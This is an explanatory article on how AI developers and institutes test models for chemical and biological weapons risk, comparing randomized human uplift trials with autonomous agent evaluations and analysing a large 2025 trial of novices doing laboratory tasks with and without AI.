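# Human uplift trials and autonomous agent evaluations for weapons-relevant tasks

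## The two kinds of test and why both exist

Companies that build large AI systems, and the government institutes that check their work, test systems before release to find out whether they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon capable of causing mass casualties. Much of this testing now relies on two kinds of experiment. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI system and compare the results. In an autonomous end-to-end evaluation, they give the AI system a goal and some tools and see whether it can complete every step without human help.

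Most of the public evidence concerns biology. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said it put biology first because an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper materials and standard laboratory kits have weakened obstacles that used to protect everyone by default.

### Assistants and agents

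All the systems under test are built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. With a chat assistant, a person types a question, reads the reply, decides whether to believe it, and does the work. An agent is the same kind of model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a piece of code, receives the result, and chooses the next action, until it treats the job as finished. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology tasks for agents, uses "agent" only for models that have software tools and somewhere to run code, and so can do complex work from beginning to end. This work can take many hours. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model produced a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30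 hours.

A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and the loop it runs in. Harnesses vary considerably in quality, so a score depends on both the model and the harness. In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card (a developer's public account of its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. It includes a coding exercise in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made a program run 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one.

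Refusals also complicate testing. Commercial models decline many requests about dangerous biology, which is desirable in a product but makes their capabilities harder to measure. Three of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested refused every version of one sensitive task, so those runs did not show whether the models could do it. Developers address this by testing a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed, but the removal is not always complete. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

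Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to get a model's best performance. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff studied failed runs, wrote new prompts to correct the failures, let the model reason at length in most tests, and reported the highest score any version reached. A tester who skimps on this can mistake a capable model for a weak one. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), raises that worry about one biological design task. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance worth about $50 at list price. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

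### Both designs on a harmless task

An example task is to plan a first twenty-litre batch of home-brewed beer and order everything it needs, within a budget and by a given date.

To run the brewing test as a human uplift trial, researchers might recruit 100 people who have never brewed and randomly assign them to two groups of 50. One group gets the internet and an AI assistant. The other, called the control arm, gets only the internet. Everyone submits a recipe, a schedule and a full shopping basket, and graders mark each plan without knowing which group it came from. They deduct a point or two for most mistakes, but some mistakes are critical failures, which would by themselves make the whole procedure fail, such as leaving yeast out of the basket. Suppose 30 of the 50 people with the assistant produce a workable plan, compared with 20 of the 50 in the control arm. The success rates are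 60% and 40%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

Uplift is the gain in a person's success at a task from having an AI system, compared with a stated alternative. The measured gain depends as much on the alternative as on the AI. The same assistant would probably look far more useful if the control group had only one library book. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, describes basic internet access as the usual alternative, but warns that search engines now include AI, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Anthropic used the tools available in 2023 as the alternative when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presumes an improvement that the data may not show, and partly because safety researchers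 use it with dangerous abilities in mind while people who study workplace performance do not.

In the autonomous version, the researchers give an agent the same goal, budget and date, along with a browser, a spreadsheet and a mock shop, and nobody answers its questions. When it stops, a program checks that the quantities are right, the deliveries are scheduled to arrive in time and the total is under budget. The researchers repeat the run, perhaps ten times, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The result is a success rate, such as seven runs in ten. This rate doesn't measure uplift, because no person took part and there is no alternative to compare it with.

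These results can differ in either direction. The agent might succeed nearly every time while the trial finds no uplift, because the participants ask vague questions or distrust good answers. A trial measures the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it together, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, pointed out in February 2026. Or the agent might fail every time by ordering a fermenter that is too small, an error a person would quickly catch, while people with the assistant do well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore advises developers to publish scores for the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Researchers can also combine the two designs by adding an agent-assisted arm, a trial group whose members can ask an agent questions and also hand it whole tasks ("order all of this by Friday").

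Neither test in the brewing example involves making beer. A good plan from a student volunteer, or a successful run in a mock shop, may not carry over to real brewers and real shops. The degree to which a result holds for people, systems and conditions outside the test is called its external validity. This is harder to establish in weapons research, because no responsible tester will have anyone perform the dangerous task. Testers instead use a proxy task, a safer one that needs similar skills, and must then argue that the skills are similar.

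### What happens on a screen and what does not

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the process of making a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition, build and release, with a further step for amplifying the effects. A coarser division is enough for choosing a test.

| Stage | In general terms | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing an aim and a method, reading, designing | Digital |
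| Acquisition | Obtaining materials, equipment and a place to work | Mixed: searching and ordering are digital, receiving and storing are physical |
| Production | Making the weapon and checking the product | Mostly physical, with digital help when something goes wrong |
| Use | Deploying it | Physical, after digital planning |

An agent on its own can attempt only tasks done on a computer or through a machine it controls, though that range is growing. Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model write the control scripts for a laboratory robot doing routine DNA assembly. A human assistant described the set-up to the model, loaded the scripts and passed back error messages, and all three attempts worked.

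The physical stages also require tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people gain by doing a task and can hardly pass on in writing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) makes the comparison that a good recipe book does not make a great chef. Researchers disagree about how much protection this offers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience. In a small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, the AI made no visible difference, but all eight participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well. The pilot is weak evidence at most, because it was so small and its protocols were basic.

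The larger trial in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that LLM assistance made no significant difference to how many novices finished a laboratory workflow. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found that many who failed at one hands-on task had already gone wrong at a step that needed only a computer, where the models had often given them bad advice. They also found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. These findings complicate the conclusion, which some readers drew from the trial, that manual skill matters more than information. Because a failure in the lab can begin with a mistake at the computer, it is risky to classify a whole task as physical and assume that better software will not affect it.

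### How quizzes stopped settling the matter

For some years developers used a cheaper test, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked by a program, that anyone can run again on the next model. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The reasoning behind these benchmarks was sound but limited. A low score nearly ruled out the risk, because a model that knows less virology than virologists do is unlikely to turn an amateur into one.

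The Virology Capabilities Test did the most to end this. It consists of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, many with images, and its writers tried to include only questions that a web search would not answer. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts, according to METR. A year later, Anthropic recorded a score of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

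A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between models. Many biology benchmarks have reached that point, and Anthropic's April 2026 system card omitted the chemical and biological tests that an earlier model had already saturated. At 57.4%, the virology test is not saturated and can still rank models, but once models had outscored the experts, a score on it could no longer reassure anyone.

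According to Ho and Berg, a poor benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous. Some of the questions resemble a science quiz. One popular set asks the model to find errors that the test's designers planted in published protocols, although a real person could look up the correct version. Even a perfect set of questions would not test the user. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks do not show whether novices can get expert answers from a model or apply them over weeks of complicated work.

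Anthropic faced this ambiguity in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy, like those of several other developers, is based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The relevant threshold was significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make such weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, though it could not show that it had, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg judged the decision largely justified, although they thought the evidence that models could enable amateurs was not strong.

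The quizzes had not tested whether a person or the model could carry out a task. Only a trial with a control arm measures whether people do better with the model than without it. Other tests measure whether the model can take the steps independently as well as explain them, and the Frontier Model Forum puts these in a separate category, "automated processes".

Both designs existed before 2025. A 2023 experiment compared attack plans written with and without language models and found no significant difference. Anthropic later ran similar planning trials with its Claude 4 models, giving participants up to two days. Those with the AI scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical failures than the internet-only group. Such results mattered more by then because the cheaper test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

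Expert opinion does not replace either kind of test. Developers routinely ask specialists to probe a model and rate its help, which is known as red teaming, but the ratings can differ widely. When three chemical-weapons specialists examined Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it zero. By then, Anthropic was already treating its strongest models, as a precaution, as able to help people with basic training towards known weapons. The open question was whether a model could substitute for the scarce specialists needed for a new kind of weapon.

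Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, asks how far these evaluations' measurements are from an estimate of actual danger. Testers who must evaluate a new model before its release date face this question in practice. They have to choose a test and a task, then decide what they can conclude about someone who intends harm from a gap of 20 percentage points or seven successful runs in ten.

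## Deciding what the test should measure

A human uplift trial and an autonomous evaluation measure different things, so testers need to know what they want to measure before they choose a design. Developers' safety policies often determine this, because each capability threshold describes people who get help from an AI system, a system that acts alone, or both.

### Uplift and autonomous scores

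C is the share of people who succeed with the internet alone, and A is the share who succeed when they also have the AI system. Uplift is either the difference, A − C, or the ratio, A ÷ C. S is an agent's success rate when it works alone.

The difference and the ratio can leave opposite impressions. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% are both a tripling, but the first adds two successes per hundred attempts and the second adds sixty. Estimating how many more attacks would succeed requires the difference, since the extra successes equal the number of attempts multiplied by A − C. This assumes that access to the AI doesn't lead more people to try, which a trial of skill cannot measure. The ratio shows how much an existing risk has grown in relative terms, but it is unstable when hardly anyone in the control arm succeeds. If one person in 50 succeeds without the AI and three in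 50 succeed with it, the ratio is 3, and one more success in the control arm would halve it. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

Uplift can't be calculated from S alone. An agent that scores 60% does far better than the average participant if C is 10%, but if C is 80%, people who trusted its work would do worse than people who ignored it. Even S and C together are not enough, because A also depends on how well people use the system.

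Human uplift also can't be used to calculate how well a model would perform the task on its own. A gain of 20 percentage points could come from a model that cannot complete the task but corrects one common mistake, or from a model that can do the entire task but whose users adopted only a fraction of what it offered.

### A worked example of delegation

A hypothetical project has two stages, planning at a computer and then working at a laboratory bench. The bench work can succeed only if the plan is correct. A person plans correctly 10% of the time with the internet and 30% of the time with an assistant. An agent working alone plans correctly 60% of the time. With a correct plan, the person's bench work succeeds 40% of the time. The overall chance of success is the product of the success rates of the two stages.

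| Who makes the plan | Correct plan | Bench work | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the internet | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Person with the assistant | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Agent, with a person carrying out its plan | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Agent, with no person involved | 60% | Not possible | 0% |

Four competent research teams could test the same system and publish four different results. Human uplift trials would find an uplift of 20 points on planning and 8 on the whole project, while autonomous evaluations would produce scores of 60% on planning and zero on the whole project. None of the teams would report the 24%, the figure that matters most if people hand the planning to the agent. Measuring it directly requires a trial with an agent-assisted arm. The uplift in that arm would be 20 points on the whole project, two and a half times the 8 points found with the chat assistant.

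The assistant triples both the rate of correct plans, from 10% to 30%, and the rate of overall success, from 4% to 12%. The difference, however, is 20 percentage points for planning and only 8 for the whole project. A cheap trial of planning can therefore stand in for an expensive trial of the whole project if the tester reports the ratio of the rates with and without the assistant, but only if correct plans succeed at the bench equally often whether or not the assistant helped make them.

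I would not take that condition for granted, and a tester shouldn't either.

 

A person who did not write the plan may not know what to do when something goes wrong. If bench success fell from 40% to 20%, a person using the agent's plan would succeed overall 12% of the time, no more often than with the assistant's help. If it fell below about 7%, the person would have done better with the internet alone. Bench success could also be higher than 40%, since a person can keep consulting the agent at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that some hands-on failures began at a computer, which suggests that real projects do not divide as neatly as this example.

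### When an agent's score is a lower bound

The 24% rests on an assumption that the person uses the agent's plan unchanged. In practice people edit. Let b be the chance that a person spoils a good plan and r the chance that they rescue a bad one. The success rate of a person who delegates is then

S × (1 − b) + (1 − S) × r

A person working with an agent scores at least as well as the agent alone when (1 − S) × r is at least S × b, where S is the agent's score alone, r is the share of bad plans the person rescues, and b is the share of good plans the person spoils. If the agent scores 60%, the person must be at least one and a half times as likely to rescue a bad plan as to spoil a good one. Someone who rescues one bad plan in five and spoils no good ones raises the score to 68%, while someone who spoils one good plan in five and rescues no bad ones lowers it to 48%.

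An agent's score is therefore a lower bound on what a person can achieve with the same model, provided they give it the same goal, tools and computing budget as the testers did and do not damage its sound work. A score from a helpful-only version is not a lower bound for a customer whose version refuses.

People who can recognise a good plan can do much better than the lower bound, because they can run the agent again. If runs were independent, three attempts would produce at least one correct plan about 94% of the time. The real figure is lower because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. Extra runs don't help people who cannot tell good plans from bad ones, because a plan picked at random is still right only 60% of the time.

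Another reason to treat scores as lower bounds concerns the model rather than its user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluation results as a lower bound on capability because fuller elicitation might bring out more. For its biology tests, OpenAI also calculates an upper figure by counting refusals as successes. On one test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63% without that adjustment and 90% with it. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 80%, so whether Astra exceeded it depended on how refusals were counted.

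In the example, the agent's score of zero on the whole project is a valid but useless lower bound. To learn what people could do with the agent, a tester has to test the stages it can attempt or include people in the experiment.

### Matching the design to the threshold

The wording of a threshold determines who has to take part in the test and what the tester should compare them with. The main thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI differ on both points.

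| Threshold | Who acts | Stated comparison | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | None | Trial with such people |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Recruiting a world-leading specialist | Trial comparing the model with the specialist |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Trial with novices |
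| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | An expert, or the model alone | None | Trial with experts, or autonomous evaluation |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | The model alone | None | Autonomous evaluation |

In its system cards, Anthropic uses the names CB-1 and CB-2 for two thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Testing for CB-1 calls for a human uplift trial whose participants have that level of training.

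CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Until May 2026, it too referred to significant help, for groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that many models already met the threshold on a very literal reading, since they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic (2026) then revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

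A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. With the model, this team could complete the whole process from design to use. Without any AI better than the best models of 2023, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to do so.

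People still do the work under this definition, but comparing the model with the internet is no longer enough. A full test would have three groups of teams working on a safe proxy task: one with 2023 tools, one with those tools and a specialist, and one with the new model. It would be worrying if the teams with the model did as well as those with a specialist. A small trial can miss a real difference between these two groups, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how close the results must be to count as equal. Specialists are also too scarce to recruit in large numbers. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead asked experts to compare the model's scientific abilities with those of sources and specialists of differing quality.

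OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's assistance with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

Researchers cannot easily recreate the internet of 2021 for a control arm. Suppose 10% of people would have succeeded with the tools of that year, 20% succeed with today's search engines and their built-in AI, and 30% succeed with the new model. A trial run today would find an uplift of 10 points, half the 20-point gain over 2021 that the threshold refers to. A trial could instead overstate the gain if useful pages have disappeared since 2021, but that seems the smaller worry.

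The Critical level in cybersecurity calls for an autonomous evaluation rather than a trial with human participants. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the level's two conditions, either of which is enough. Under the first, a model finds previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develops working exploits for them "without human intervention". Under the second, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given "only a high level desired goal". A human trial could not show that a model meets either condition, because the participant might have contributed to any success. An autonomous evaluation can, and it can score the agent on the whole attack, since a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical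 level.

A model reaches the Critical level in biology either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to tools and equipment. These criteria need different evidence. A well-chosen test can rule out the second criterion by showing that the model fails at one necessary step. The same failure is only weak evidence against the first, because the expert may be able to do that step unaided. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached Critical based on four tests of biological prediction and design. That reasoning is stronger for the model working alone than for the model helping an expert.

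Thresholds that refer to help also cover agents. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the relevant question was still whether it could help a novice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that it could, though the company applied the stronger safeguards anyway. A suitable trial for this case lets novices delegate tasks to the agent. In the worked example, a tester who gave novices only a chat assistant would have missed more than half of the uplift.

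None of these definitions includes a number. "Significantly" and "meaningful" could describe a gain of 5 points or 50, and with enough participants, even a 2-point gain can be statistically significant. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Testers therefore have to choose a figure themselves, preferably before they see the data. The definitions may change again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would develop its framework further.

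### Novices or experts

Both companies have thresholds for people with little training and for people with a lot, but researchers disagree about which group's uplift deserves more attention. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level and was concerned about "novice uplift". OpenAI gives a different reason for each level. It says that help for novices could make attacks with known agents more frequent, while an expert with a new threat could kill millions of people, with few defences available.

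The best argument for concentrating on novices is that there are so many of them. If a tiny fraction of people would commit mass murder given the means, and that fraction is the same at every level of training, then most of those people have no advanced training in biology. Experts' success rates also have less room to improve, since someone who already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

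Those who would rather study experts reply that experts benefit earlier. They know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, and many are held back by only one or two gaps in their knowledge. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. In a hypothetical project with five steps that must all succeed, a novice has a 10% chance at each step, while a partly trained person has a 90% chance at four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth. A weak model raises anyone's chance to 20% at any step where it was lower, and a strong model raises it to 50%.

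| | No AI | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.001% | 0.03% | 3.1% |
| Partly trained person | 6.6% | 13.1% | 32.8% |

The weak model doubles the partly trained person's chance of success. It raises the novice's chance by about three in ten thousand, which no affordable trial could detect. A tester who studied only novices would correctly report no uplift for them, but would miss that the model had already made a more capable group considerably more dangerous.

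The argument from numbers still holds, but its strength depends on the model. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every partly trained person, and members of both groups are equally likely to make an attempt. Novices then account for about five times as many of the extra successes as partly trained people with the weak model, and about 120 times as many with the strong one. For the partly trained to matter more with the strong model, each would have to be over 120 times as likely as a novice to try, or cause over 120 times as much harm, or some combination of the two.

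The disagreement therefore depends on who makes attempts and how much damage they do. Past attacks offer some support for the expert side. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher. But these attacks happened when novices had almost no chance of success. Novices may be absent from the record because they lacked the ability rather than the intent, and AI could change their ability. The gap in numbers between beginners and experts is also narrower under the thresholds, because both companies define a beginner as someone with a basic technical background, which most of the public lacks.

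In Anthropic's tests, biology PhD graduates used Claude Mythos Preview to construct catastrophic scenarios. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic took this as support for seeing the model as a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". The results show that experts reach a higher level, but only suggest that they gain more from the model. Showing that would require comparing experts who have the model with experts who don't.

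Such a comparison should also record time. Anthropic found that the model might save even experts substantial time. Success rates alone would miss this, because an expert who finishes in three months instead of a year succeeds either way. Partly trained people are easier to study than leading specialists because there are far more of them and they still have room to improve. Recording their results at each step would show whether the model fills the particular gaps that held them back.

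## Running a randomized trial with human participants

The largest public trial of AI assistance for beginners in laboratory biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used only low-risk materials. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models then available. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it.

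Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of the participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. How reassuring this result is depends largely on decisions the organisers made before the laboratory work began, and every team that runs such a trial has to make the same decisions.

### Participants and arms

Nobody can recruit would-be attackers, so every trial uses stand-ins. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials. They described relying on students and professionals whose motives and constraints differ systematically from an attacker's. Active Site's novices were adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they had slightly less training than the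 person in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, who might have a complete science degree. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, whereas someone planning an attack might work at it every day for a year.

In this trial, 25 participants (12 in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm) dropped out or missed more than four of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them as failures in their main analysis. Excluding them would have undone some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who persist with AI may differ from those who persist without it.

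Search engines now answer questions with AI, so a control group with unrestricted internet access would receive part of the treatment. Active Site blocked all known AI tools, including the summaries in search results, on both its laptops and its network. Control participants could search, watch videos and read forums, but they couldn't post questions, because replies would have given them another form of assistance. Their internet access therefore resembled what people had before AI tools became common. This baseline suits a threshold like OpenAI's, which refers to the tools of 2021, better than it suits a developer measuring what a new model adds to the tools people already have.

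Control participants may also cheat by using AI. One expert in Paskov and colleagues contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where people in the control group probably can't get the drug. In an uplift study, anyone can open a chatbot on a phone. Active Site issued its own laptops and phones, kept the two arms in separate spaces and forbade study at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Cheating makes an AI look less useful than it is. If a fifth of a control group got the full benefit of the AI, a true uplift of 15 points would appear as 12.

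### Model access, training and time

Commercial models refuse many dangerous questions, so if a trial of the ordinary product finds no uplift, researchers cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a test of maximum performance may require special access with the safeguards removed. In Active Site's trial, the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The models were not necessarily helpful-only, since a model without a classifier can still refuse.

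Testers must also decide whether to keep the model version fixed throughout the trial, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. One expert told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and the team could not return to the earlier version. Active Site let participants switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. Everyone in the AI arm received the new models at the same time, so the comparison between the arms remains fair. But the result applies to a changing set of models, so a developer could not use it directly to make a decision about one of them.

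People who have never used a chatbot may get little help from a good one. Most of the experts consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in safety trials should already know such tools or receive some training. Active Site gave all 153 participants a four-hour introductory course before assigning them to arms. If only the AI arm had taken the course, the difference between the arms would have included the effect of the course as well as that of the AI.

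Four hours may not have been enough. The AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture to the OpenAI or Google models, where the researchers could check. A photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture (growing human cells and keeping them alive), the only core task with enough successes for the comparison. Extra use may still have helped, because people may turn to an AI more often when they are struggling.

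The participants had 156 hours of laboratory time, and any such limit affects the result. Almost everyone in both arms fails if the limit is too short, but patient people may succeed without AI if it is long enough. An AI that only saves people time can appear to enable them to do something they otherwise couldn't if the deadline falls between the two groups' finishing times. In Active Site's trial, the median time to succeed at cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 without. If the organisers had stopped on day 38, more than half of the AI arm and less than half of the control arm would have succeeded.

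### Endpoint and grading

A trial's primary endpoint is the outcome used for its main comparison. Active Site chose success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and the production of a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring genetic material. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

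Requiring success at all three core tasks fits the threat, since a person who fails at any of them cannot produce a virus. But few people succeed at all three. Even a person with a 50% chance at each task, independent of the others, has only a 12.5% chance of completing all three. Recording only final success would give researchers almost no information about the participants who failed, including those who nearly succeeded. Active Site therefore also recorded success at each task, success at an easier milestone within each task, and the step at which each participant stopped.

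Participants always know whether they have an AI, and their expectations can affect how they work, but the graders don't have to know who had one. Active Site's participants submitted samples under coded names, and two couriers shuffled the samples from both arms together. Staff who did not know which arm each sample came from then measured the samples against numerical criteria.

Keeping graders blind is harder with written work. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a trial in which people answered questions about biological threats, the graders did not see which answers came from people with access to AI, but those answers tended to be longer, so a grader might have guessed. OpenAI also suspected that some of the apparent gain in completeness came from the AI writing down details that a person had found but left out.

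### Pre-registration

Researchers pre-register a trial by filing its design and planned analysis before they see the results, which stops them from choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards. Active Site registered its design before participants began. It registered the full statistical plan after they had started, but before the analysts knew who was in which arm.

The organisers needed this protection because they changed several things along the way. On the second day, they relaxed the entry requirement for the later tasks because so few people had passed the warm-up. They later replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers, and cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They made both of these changes before the unblinding, so they could not have chosen them to produce a preferred result.

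### Ethics and information security

A human-subjects review board and a biosafety committee approved Active Site's trial, and safety officers watched the participants work. The organisers chose tasks that used unrelated biological materials, so that no task produced the ingredients for a dangerous next step. An advisory board considered the risks of publishing the results. It included a representative from each of two of the trial's funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models. Hong and colleagues state that the funders were consulted but had no authority over the design.

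Participants who write plans during a trial could leave with a better plan for an attack than they could have written beforehand. OpenAI vetted its participants, supervised them in five-hour sessions and based each of its five tasks on a different biological agent, so that nobody worked through the whole process for one agent. It also withheld the task list and the grading criteria.

These precautions limit what a trial can show. For security reasons, the models in OpenAI's study ran without web browsing or data-analysis tools, which probably made them less useful. Secrecy also makes results hard to interpret. One expert in Paskov and colleagues' paper complained that developers' reports often leave readers unsure whether participants had a day or a week.

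### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, and obtained a P value of 0.759. This is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The value is above 0.5 because the AI group did slightly worse.

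| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
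| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports higher success rates with AI on four of five individual tasks, but none of the differences is significant. Cell culture comes closest, and among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference on that task was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (80% with AI against 62.5% without, P = 0.025). This is suggestive at best, because selecting people by attendance weakens the random comparison and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. A standard correction for their four secondary outcomes would lower the threshold to 0.0125.

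The AI arm did worse on only one task, cloning. Participants' transcripts show that the models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials, which may explain the result. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate as those without it.

Records of partial progress favour AI more consistently. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist.

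Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from loose assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

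Pooling makes better use of sparse data, but it assumes that the tasks have something in common, and the researchers used it only after low completion rates had weakened their planned tests. The best guess from these figures is a modest benefit, though it is quite possible that there is none.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

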